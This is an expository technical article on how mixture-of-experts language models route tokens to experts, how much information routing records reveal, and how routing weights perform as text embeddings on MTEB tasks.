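# What the routing weights of mixture-of-experts language models reveal about meaning and task

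## How a router chooses experts and what can be recorded from it

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Only a few of them process each token, or piece of text, so developers can enlarge the model without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses about 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Most leading models whose design is public now work this way. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that all of the top ten on the comparison site Artificial Analysis did.

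At each MoE layer, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. People who never see the text may still obtain a record of these choices. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) gives the example of distributed inference, where several machines share the work of running one model and a malicious host can observe the routing of other people's prompts. Researchers also log routing choices to study how processing is organised within the models. In both cases, it matters how much the record reveals about the text.

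### One routing decision

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 entries. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, there are 24 layers and each hidden state has 2,880 numbers. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The hidden state of "bank" therefore comes to depend on whether "river" or "savings" preceded it, although the vocabulary entry is the same.

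In an MoE layer the experts take the place of the single feed-forward network. The router takes the hidden state as attention has left it and gives every expert a score. It is a tiny part of the whole, 0.018% of the parameters in the larger set-up of *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025). In open models it is usually just a matrix with one row per expert, a form that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes as standard. With h for the hidden state and W for the router matrix, the computation that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, set out is typical:

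1. The router multiplies the matrix by the hidden state, z = Wh. The results are the router logits, one raw score per expert.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities over all the experts, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These are the routing weights.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the rest. The set of survivors is the expert selection.
4. The layer divides each surviving probability by the sum of the survivors, so that they add up to 1 again.
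5. Each selected expert transforms the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its renormalised weight.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 gets softmax probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router keeps experts 1 and 2 and renormalises their weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 times expert 1's output plus 0.27 times expert 2's. A second token, with logits 3, 0, −1 and −2, gets probabilities of about 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The router keeps the same two experts, but their weights are now about 0.95 and 0.05. A record of only which experts ran would not distinguish the two tokens.

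Actual models vary these steps. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists two common options, which are to replace softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each expert independently of the others, and to skip the renormalisation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard layer without renormalisation, in which case the two outputs in the first example would have weights of 0.64 and 0.24. gpt-oss-20b applies softmax only to the four selected logits, which gives the same result as steps 2 to 4 because the contribution of the unselected experts cancels out.

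In the first few layers of DeepSeek's latest model family, a fixed hash function of each token's vocabulary number determines the experts, regardless of context (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The list of tokens is therefore enough to work out the expert selections at those layers, and the selections add no information to it.

### What each kind of record keeps

A readout is any record of routing used as data about the input. Studies use several kinds, of which router logits contain the most information. Converting logits to routing weights loses only their common level, a constant added to every logit, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, logits of 12, 11, 10 and 9 produce exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1, 0 and −1. Top-k selection also ignores the common level, as *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026)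 points out, so in a softmax router it doesn't affect what the layer does.

Recording only which experts were selected loses much more information. Nuriyev and Kulp define a selection as an unordered set of experts, without their scores. It omits the ranking of the selected experts and doesn't distinguish an expert that narrowly missed selection from one that ranked last. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so a selection can carry about 15 bits of information per layer. Over the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, Nuriyev and Kulp calculate an upper limit of about 363 bits per token, while identifying one entry in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18. The limit is extremely loose because selections at different layers are correlated, and Nuriyev and Kulp warn against reading it as bits of token identity. Still, it doesn't rule out selections carrying a good deal of information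 besides the vocabulary item.

A routing signature summarises a whole text. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, counts how many times each expert runs at each layer and divides by the total for that layer:

s(ℓ, e) = A(ℓ, e) / Σₑ′ A(ℓ, e′)

Here A(ℓ, e) is the number of times that expert e runs at layer ℓ. A text of any length becomes a fixed-length list of shares. The list does not record the order of the tokens or which experts ran on the same token. For example, two tokens that use experts {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the same signature as two tokens that use {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

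An expert path records a single token's top-scoring expert from layer to layer. Ye and colleagues, for example, group tokens that share the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. A path leaves out the other selected experts, and through all 24 layers of that model it could carry at most 120 bits. But it does show which selected expert scored highest, which the unordered set does not. A token with logits 1, 2, 0 and −1 has the same selection as the first token in the example above but a different path, because expert 2 now scores highest. The ranking from rich to poor is therefore only rough at the lower end, which includes both paths for single tokens and signatures for texts.

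The size of the record also depends on the model. The table lists four models that researchers often use. The OLMoE figures come from Avinash, the rest come from *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible selections at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
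| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6, plus 2 always active | about 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | about 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | about 1.4 trillion |

Because of these differences, results from studies that use different readouts are not directly comparable, even where the data look alike. Avinash's signatures for OLMoE have 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers, which are selection counts pooled over many tokens. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, also get 1,024 numbers per text from OLMoE, but they use the routing weights of the last token alone, with a probability for every expert, including those that never ran. If one method did better at a task, the cause might be the type of score, the pooling or the position of the token. Some researchers have good reason to use more than one readout in the same paper. Wang,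 Fayyaz and Peng, for example, classify text by its logits, which keep the most detail, and use selections to see which experts took part.

### Load balancing and always-active experts

Routing does not simply follow whatever division of labour would suit the text. Without some counter-pressure in training, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then receive most of the training updates and pull further ahead. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, add a practical reason to avoid this: developers spread experts over many processors, and the busiest one holds up the rest. The usual remedy is a penalty, the load-balancing loss, which training minimises together with the model's prediction error. For N experts it is

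N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one selected per token, perfectly even use yields 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with near certainty, the penalty is close to 4.

How much this penalty flattens the routing record depends on the batch of text over which the training software computes it. Many frameworks use a micro-batch of only a few sequences. If those sequences are all code, the penalty still pushes the router to spread them over every expert. Qiu and colleagues trained models this way and found that no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, with little difference between domains. When they balanced over the global batch, which mixes many kinds of text, several experts passed 0.2 on mathematics and the domains differed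 visibly. A weak domain signal in one model's routing may therefore result from how that model was trained, so it is poor evidence about MoE models in general.

*Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a different method, which DeepSeek-V3 uses to balance its experts. Each expert has a bias that training lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises otherwise. The router uses this bias to choose experts but not to weight them. It can therefore choose an expert with a lower score over one with a higher score if the first has a more favourable bias, so the selection cannot always be reconstructed from the scores alone.

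Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that shared experts hold knowledge all tokens need, so the routed experts need not each hold a copy of it. Because shared experts always run, their activation gives no information about a token, and analyses of routing leave them out. Part of the model's work therefore never appears in any routing readout. Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared expert, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found no measurable gain in quality from adding one to a smaller model.

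### Prompt processing and generation

A model first processes the prompt, the text that a user supplies, and can take all its tokens in a single pass. It then generates an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before computing the next. The router works the same way in both phases, and a token's routing can reflect only that token and the ones before it. But routing recorded during generation concerns text the model is writing rather than text it was given.

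Findings from one phase need not hold in the other. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) tested Ling-mini on pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain two different concepts in the same style. Expert usage was nearly identical within each pair during prompt processing. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompt phase indicated which pairs would diverge. Nuriyev and Kulp's data come entirely from prompt processing, whereas Avinash let the model generate 32 tokens for each prompt and recorded each token's phase.

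### What a probe can show

To find out whether a readout contains some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the readout to predict a label such as the topic of the text. They fit the probe on some examples and test it on others. If it beats chance on the new examples, the readout contains the information in a form that a simple function can extract.

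A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Ye and colleagues isolated the part of each hidden state that mathematically cannot influence the router at that layer. A probe given only this part still predicted the top-scoring expert correctly about 67% of the time, because this part is correlated with the part that does influence the router. Similarly, a probe may find that an expert is active whenever the text is mathematical, but this does not establish that the expert does any mathematics. Testing that requires switching the expert off or forcing it on and observing the output.

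A probe may also detect something other than what its labels name. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used 750 tasks in three equal groups, labelled deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, but each group came from a different question set with its own layout. A classifier could get the label right by recognising the layout, and the paper concludes that this is what happened. Routing studies run the same risk whenever their categories differ in vocabulary. Prompts that ask for code contain different words from prompts that ask for a story, so counting those words would separate many of them without any routing data.

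For a fixed model, the text determines the routing, apart from occasional numerical flips, so a readout of the routing cannot contain anything that the complete, ordered text does not. It could still be more useful than a list of the tokens if it makes explicit, at a single position, something that otherwise emerges only from reading the surrounding words. On the token-identity account, expert choice depends mainly on the vocabulary item and hardly on its context, so the routing does little of this and a readout is a re-encoded copy of the token list. If that account is wrong, the same token should take different experts when its meaning or function changes, and a simple classifier given the routing should outperform an equally simple one given the words.

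## What a linear router can and cannot pass on

Some limits on what routing can reveal follow from the router's arithmetic alone. The routing at a given layer depends only on the hidden state, so two tokens with the same hidden state get the same routing. The routing at that layer therefore cannot contain any information about the text that the hidden state lacks.

The router may still make some of the information in the hidden state easier to read. Suppose the hidden state is a single number x and three experts have logits x, 0 and −x. The tokens of interest have x = 2 or x = −2, and the rest have x = 0. No single cut-off on x separates the two groups, but a cut-off on the second expert's routing weight does, because that weight is 0.33 when x is 0 and 0.12 when x is 2 or −2. A simple probe on the routing can therefore do better than an equally simple probe on the hidden state, even though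 the routing contains no more information.

The limit also applies to one layer at a time. A readout from all layers depends on every layer's hidden state, so it can preserve information that later layers have overwritten. Nuriyev and Kulp cite an argument that, in models of this kind, different texts almost surely produce different hidden states, in which case exact arithmetic would lose nothing. But real hardware rounds numbers, and a probe cannot use a trace that survives only in the last decimal places. In practice, then, a record of all layers can hold more usable information than the final hidden state.

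### Directions that cannot affect routing

Each router logit is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of the router matrix, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Suppose hidden states have three numbers (a, b, c) and the router has two experts, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The logits are then a and b. Both rows multiply c by zero, so the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) both get logits of 2 and 1 and routing weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If c encoded the tense of a verb, the routing at this layer would not reflect it. The selected expert would still receive c, because experts process the whole hidden state.

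Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the softmax weights nor the top-k selection, so one more direction in the state has no effect on routing. For example, the state (4, 3, 0) gets the same routing weights as (2, 1, 0). Two of the three directions affect the logits, but only one affects the routing weights or the selection.

The same reasoning works at any size. With E experts and a hidden state of d dimensions, Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a router-visible part, which lies in the space spanned by the router's rows, and a router-blind part, which is at right angles to all of them. The router-visible part has at most E dimensions. The router-blind part has a dot product of zero with every row, so it can't change any logit. To remove the common level as well, *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* subtracts the average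 row from every row. The centred rows add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and together they span at most E − 1 directions. In a trained model, each of these directions is usually a mixture of many coordinates.

OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and hidden states with 2,048 dimensions. At most 64 directions, about 3% of the total, can affect its router logits, and at most 63 can affect its routing weights or expert selections. For gpt-oss-20b, at most 31 of 2,880 directions, about 1%, can affect the weights or selections. Trained routers appear to use as many directions as they can. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry* measured four models and found that the centred router had the largest possible rank in each, including 63 for OLMoE. Keeping only those directions reproduced every expert selection. In the same paper, a linear readout trained on the 63 directions along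 which OLMoE's hidden states vary most recovered only 67% of the selected experts, against 99.8% for the router's own directions.

OLMoE's routing can reveal some of what is in the blind 97% of the hidden state, because the blind part is correlated with the visible part, as the probe by Ye and colleagues showed. If c always equalled a in the small example, an observer could learn a great deal about c from the routing, even though c had no influence on it. The blind part at one layer can also affect routing at the next, since each layer has its own router and the model revises the hidden state in between. Ye and colleagues found that the blind part at one layer was the best predictor of the top-scoring expert at the next. Their probes were right about 65–75% of the time with the blind part and about 35% with the visible part.

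The router's rank determines which differences between hidden states can affect its output, but not how much information that output can carry. Even one real number could encode a whole book if it had enough decimal places. The amount of information is easiest to work out for expert selections, because there are only finitely many of them.

### How many bits a selection can carry

A router that selects k experts out of n has "n choose k" possible selections, so one selection can carry at most log₂ of that number in bits. Mixtral, an early open MoE model described in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), selects 2 experts out of 8. There are 28 such pairs, so the limit is 4.8 bits per layer. The table compares this limit with those of two newer models.

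| Model | Experts selected | Directions that can affect the selection | Ceiling per layer | Layers | Ceiling over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | at most 7 | 4.8 bits | 32 | 154 bits |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | at most 31 | 15.1 bits | 24 | 363 bits |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | at most 63 | 32.0 bits | 16 | 513 bits |

One layer of gpt-oss-20b has fewer possible expert selections than the vocabulary has entries, so the selection at that layer cannot identify every token, even if it depended only on the token. Two layers together have more than enough combinations, and in OLMoE a single layer has enough. These counts are only upper limits on how many tokens the selections could distinguish.

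The selections carry much less information than these ceilings allow. A layer reaches its ceiling only if all selections are equally common, but trained routers select some experts and combinations more often than others. Correlation between layers lowers the total further. Nuriyev and Kulp found a large overlap among the first seven layers of gpt-oss-20b, and their measured total of 206 bits per token still counts that overlap more than once. Neighbouring tokens also overlap, so a hundred tokens carry less than a hundred times as much information as one. *Mixtral of Experts* reports that consecutive tokens go to the same experts at close to the chance rate in the first layer, but well above it in the middle and last layers.

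A router's linearity can also lower the ceiling by making some selections impossible when the router has too few dimensions. For example, suppose a router selects two of four experts whose rows, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), form the corners of a square. Experts at opposite corners always have opposite logits, so the router never selects both and can produce only four of the six possible pairs. With a third dimension, suitably chosen rows can produce all six.

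Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, worked out how many dimensions a router needs in general. They scale the expert vectors and the projected hidden states to a length of at most 1, and require the scores of selected and unselected experts to differ by at least η. A router with r dimensions can then produce at most

(1 + 2/η)ʳ

different selections. For η = 0.1, producing all 4.4 billion selections in an OLMoE layer takes at least 8 dimensions. Wong and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed k, a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts is enough. OLMoE's 63 directions are more than sufficient: at full rank some vector exists for every pattern of relative logits, and so for every selection. Linearity does not bring the ceiling down. But a vector that would produce a given selection may never occur as the hidden state of any actual text,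 which is one more reason why the ceilings are loose.

### Close hidden states get close logits

The bounds so far ignore where hidden states actually lie. Wang and colleagues, in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from a basic property of linear maps, which is that they can stretch a distance only by a limited factor. For two hidden states h₁ and h₂ and a router matrix W,

‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

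where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router stretches any vector. If that factor is 3 and two hidden states are 0.1 apart, their logits are at most 0.3 apart. Proposition 1 of the paper refines this by taking account of the data. It applies the stretch factor only to the r directions in which hidden states vary most, and puts the remaining directions in a separate term:

‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

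Here Π keeps the r main directions and I − Π keeps the others. If nearly all the variation lies in the main directions, the second term is small.

Both inequalities allow distant hidden states to have close logits. In the three-dimensional example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are 50 apart and have the same logits. If we plot the distance between hidden states against the distance between logits for many pairs of tokens, the points should therefore form a triangle. The distance between logits should be small for all pairs with close states and range from small to large for pairs with distant states.

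Wang and colleagues found this triangle in the middle layer of five pretrained models, using all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts. They then compared pairs of whole texts, drawn from 100 web texts and 100 about mathematics, measuring how similar their averaged hidden states were and how similarly they used the experts. In all five models, texts with more similar averaged states used the experts more similarly, and in some models the triangle appeared again. Pairs that mixed a web text with a mathematical one tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from a single collection, which would explain why earlier studies saw different domains use different experts.

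The first inequality is true, but it is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. The triangle is a counterexample to "necessary", and the paper later notes that different hidden states can activate similar experts. The bound is also loose in practice, since the actual differences between logits in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were far below both versions of it.

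"Sufficient" holds for logits but only approximately for selections. If a router selects two experts and the logits are 3, 1.1, 1.0 and −2, lowering the second logit by 0.06 and raising the third by 0.06 changes which experts are selected. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry* states that the selection is certain to stay the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one. Wang and colleagues removed the directions in which hidden states vary least, keeping 1,200 out of 2,048. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of those changes may only be swaps within the selected set, but directions that contribute little to the distance between hidden states clearly influence the lower-ranked choices.

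An observer has to use the proposition in reverse, inferring the hidden state from the routing. If the stretch factor is 3 and two tokens' logits are 6 apart, their hidden states must be at least 2 apart. But if the logits are identical, we can't tell how close the hidden states are. Different routing is therefore firm evidence that the model represents two tokens differently, while similar routing is only a hint that it represents them alike. Either one is evidence about meaning only if tokens with similar meanings have hidden states that lie close together.

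### What load balancing hides

Proposition 2 concerns directions that could affect routing but that training makes the router insensitive to. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ varies by token and averages to zero. If μ raises one expert's logit more than the others', it does so for every token, and that expert gets too many of them, which load balancing penalises.

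A router selects one of two experts for each of two tokens, whose states are (3, 1) and (3, −1). If the router's weight rows are (1, 1) and (0, −1), the logits are 4 and −1 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second, so both tokens go to expert 1. If the second row is instead (1, −1), the shared first coordinate adds 3 to both logits and only the second coordinate affects the choice. The logits are then 4 and 2 for the first token and 2 and 4 for the second, so each expert gets one token.

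The proof generalises this by assuming that the logits are small. Softmax is then nearly linear, so each expert's probability is about 1/E, plus 1/E times the amount by which its logit exceeds the average. Averaging over all tokens removes the ξ terms and leaves only the effect of μ. Average usage is therefore even only if μ adds the same amount to every logit, in which case the shared direction has no influence on routing.

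What counts as shared matters for a readout. The fact that a text is code is shared across a batch that contains only code, but not across a mixed batch. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why balancing over small batches weakened the domain signal in the models of Qiu and colleagues, but did not train models to test it.

Wang and colleagues also expect the effect to be only partial in real models, since training minimises prediction error at the same time. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not become much more alike, and the router gives the shared direction less weight. Trinity-Mini, trained without a balancing loss, shows no such suppression. This comparison is weak evidence for the proposition because the two models also used different optimisers, and because Trinity-Mini's hidden states did not become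 more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each from the same starting point, one with a balancing loss and the other with only the adjustable biases described earlier. The balancing loss depends on the probability of every expert, so each token updates every row of the router, including the rows of experts that did not process it. In the three layers examined, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57–0.63 with the loss and 0.13–0.32 without it. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss leaves softmax with less signal for telling experts apart.

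High cosine similarity between the router's rows does not alone establish that the routing has lost information. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a similarity of 0.92, yet the difference between the two logits stays the same for every hidden state. A component that all rows share cancels out in softmax, as Proposition 2 predicts for the shared direction. Testing whether the routing has lost information would require comparing the rows after subtracting their average.

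### Does specialisation belong to the representation?

From Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues infer that expert specialisation is a property of the space of hidden states and not of the routing architecture. This is partly right for a fully trained model. The same router matrix processes every token at a layer, so two tokens can be routed differently only if their hidden states differ. But the matrix determines which differences affect routing, and one with a different set of 63 visible directions would group the same hidden states differently.

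Some experiments suggest that the router does not need to learn much. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) removed the router matrix from a small model with eight experts per layer and used the last eight numbers of the hidden state as logits. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model's perplexity was 18.9, against 19.3 with a learned router (lower is better). On WikiText it was slightly worse, 27.4 against 26.7. Choosing experts at random for each token raised perplexity to 35.0 on LAMBADA and 34.6 on WikiText, so it matters that routing depends on the hidden state. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) similarly found that routers frozen at their random starting values performed almost as well as learned ones.

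However, these results count against the other half of the inference. The last eight coordinates had no special meaning before training. Afterwards, tokens that went to different experts were more separated along those coordinates than along randomly chosen others. Routing on eight coordinates picked at random before training worked just as well. The model had adapted its representation to the router by learning to put the relevant distinctions in whichever coordinates the router used.

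Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, had already derived a mechanism for this. The hidden state influences the layer's output in two ways, through the expert's computation and through the routing weight that multiplies the result. The training signal that flows back through the routing weight is a weighted sum of the router's own rows:

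c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c_N e_N

where eⱼ is the row for expert j and cⱼ is a number that depends on the prediction error. This part of the signal therefore changes earlier layers so as to move the hidden state along router-visible directions. Chi and colleagues argue that it draws together tokens that go to the same expert. The signal through the expert's computation has no such restriction, so the result is a tendency and not a complete collapse.

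Ahrac and colleagues found a corresponding link between the router and the experts, which they call geometric coupling. An expert's logit is the dot product of its router row with the hidden state x, so the training update to that row is a multiple of x. The neurons at the expert's input also compute dot products with x, so their updates are multiples of x too. Without a balancing loss, an expert that did not process the token gets neither update. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights therefore both become weighted sums of the hidden states of the tokens that the expert has processed. This makes the two likely to align but does not guarantee it, because the coefficients in the two sums differ and the AdamW optimiser rescales each coordinate separately.

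Ahrac and colleagues looked for the coupling in trained models by running OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Among selected experts, a higher router score was associated with a stronger response from the expert's input neurons in all three models. Selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE, but in the other two models this depended on the layer and on which of the expert's two input matrices they measured.

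They also built a router from this history alone. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and a new token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to its own hidden state, with a bias to keep the load even. In a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity on the training data was 15.40 with this router and 15.01 with a learned one. Much of what a router learns, at least at this size, is apparently a summary of the tokens its experts have already received. The summary is made of hidden states, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but earlier routing determined which ones it includes. Specialisation is therefore better described as a joint product of the representation, the router and the experts.

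In most layers of OLMoE, the directions that determine the routing also carry information that the experts use to predict text. Ahrac and colleagues removed the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection and the routing weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, the prediction error rose by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 other directions taken from the expert's own weights. In the remaining layer, the error fell slightly.

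## Routing weights used as text embeddings

One way to test whether texts with similar meanings get similar routing weights is to use the weights as a text embedding, a vector that represents a whole text. A good embedding places texts with similar meanings close together. Software uses embeddings to find documents that answer a query without repeating its words, group articles by topic, and detect duplicate questions.

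Developers usually train a model specially to produce text embeddings. In October 2024, Li and Zhou reported that the routing weights of an ordinary MoE model work as an embedding without any further training, and that combining them with the model's last hidden state works better than using either alone. They presented the work as a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They also claim in the abstract that routing weights focus on "high-level semantics", which is much harder to establish.

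### How MTEB scores an embedding

To compare two embeddings, software usually computes their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, however long they are.

Li and Zhou report results for six kinds of task from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Muennighoff and colleagues released MTEB in 2022, and it became the standard test of embeddings.

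| Task | What MTEB does with the embeddings | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fits a simple classifier on some texts and tests it on others | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Groups the texts and compares the groups with known topics | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Uses similarity to decide whether two texts match | Average precision |
| Re-ranking | Sorts candidate texts by their similarity to a query | Mean average precision |
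| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Compares similarities with human ratings of the same sentence pairs | Spearman correlation |
| Summarisation | Compares machine summaries with human ones, and the similarities with human quality ratings | Spearman correlation |

All scores here are multiplied by 100. Averages over the six tasks are only a rough guide, because the same score can mean different things on different tasks. For example, random guessing between two equally common labels scores 50 in classification, but 50 is a modest but real result on semantic textual similarity (STS). Li and Zhou also list retrieval, the search for relevant documents in a large collection, when describing their set-up, but they report no scores for it.

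Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose people rate four sentence pairs 5, 4, 2 and 1 for similarity, and an embedding gives them cosines of 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60, which swaps the two middle pairs. With n pairs, and d for the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 on the scale used here. Cosines of 0.995, 0.980, 0.985 and 0.960 would also give 80. An embedding can therefore do well on STS even if differences in meaning change it only slightly, as long as its cosines put the pairs in the right order.

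### From routing weights to an embedding

The method has four steps:

1. Run the text through the model, with or without a prompt around it.
2. At each layer, take the last token's routing weights for all the experts.
3. Join the lists from all the layers into one long vector.
4. Compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

The last token is a natural choice because only its hidden state can draw on the whole text. Li and Zhou's layer and expert counts give a vector of 28 × 64 = 1,792 numbers for DeepSeekMoE-16B, 24 × 60 = 1,440 for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and 16 × 64 = 1,024 for OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE's last hidden state, the usual training-free embedding, has 2,048 numbers.

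In a model with two layers of two experts each, one text might have routing weights (0.9, 0.1) at the first layer and (0.6, 0.4) at the second, while another has (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Joining each text's weights gives the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, although the largest second-layer weight goes to a different expert for each text.

The similarity depends mostly on the layers where the router strongly prefers a few experts, because the squares of the weights are larger there. They add up to nearly 1 if the router puts nearly all its weight on one expert, but only about 0.016 if it spreads its weight evenly over 64 experts.

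Li and Zhou combine routing weights with the last hidden state in two ways. One is to join the two vectors and take the cosine of the result. The other is to compute the two similarities separately and add them:

sim = sim_HS + α × sim_RW

Here HS stands for the hidden state, RW for the routing weights, and α is a number that the researcher chooses. The two methods are closer than they look. If all hidden states have length H and all routing vectors have length R, the cosine of the joined vectors is

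(H² × sim_HS + R² × sim_RW) / (H² + R²)

which ranks pairs exactly as the weighted sum does with α = R²/H². Joining the vectors lets their lengths set the balance between the two, while the weighted sum leaves it to the researcher.

### Results with and without the one-word prompt

A language model uses its last hidden state to predict the next token. After a full stop, that state may mostly reflect how the next sentence is likely to begin, which makes it a poor summary of the text. PromptEOL, a template that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by placing the text in the prompt *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:*, so that the most likely next token is a word that sums up the text.

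The table gives the averages that Li and Zhou report over the six tasks.

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Joined vectors | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | none | 35.36 | 35.91 | 40.03 | 43.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | none | 35.18 | 29.46 | 39.35 | 42.25 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | none | 36.26 | 38.10 | 41.03 | 42.69 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | one word | 42.30 | 44.01 | 50.42 | 53.28 |
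| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | one word | 51.67 | 42.07 | 51.43 | 55.04 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | one word | 53.72 | 42.38 | 52.73 | 55.16 |

Routing weights help most where the hidden state is a poor embedding. Without a prompt, routing weights alone slightly outperform the hidden state in two models and do clearly worse in the third. With the prompt, the hidden state outperforms routing weights by about 10 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 11 in OLMoE. The weighted sum scores highest in every row, but in those two models the prompt cuts its lead over the hidden state from about 7 points to 3.4 and 1.4, respectively.

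DeepSeekMoE seems to be an exception. With the prompt, the weighted sum leads by 11 points, which Li and Zhou highlight as a 26% improvement, but some of the underlying scores look wrong. The prompt raised the hidden state's re-ranking average by more than 11 points in each of the other models, yet in DeepSeekMoE two of the hidden state's three re-ranking scores are identical to two decimal places with and without the prompt. The routing weights also have two such repeats. On a dataset of paired tweets, the prompt lowered DeepSeekMoE's hidden-state score from 49 to 37, while in both other models it raised the score to more than 82. Replacing these doubtful figures with the average of the other two models would give the hidden state about 48 and the routing weights about 45. The DeepSeekMoE results are therefore poor evidence that routing weights can beat a well-prompted hidden state.

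The averages also hide a consistent difference between tasks. In all six rows, routing weights scored lower than the hidden state on clustering and higher on summarisation. The summarisation result means little, because scores on that task barely track embedding quality. The supervised version of SimCSE, a model trained to produce embeddings, scored 23.31 on it, below the 28.87 for GloVe, which gives each word the same vector regardless of context.

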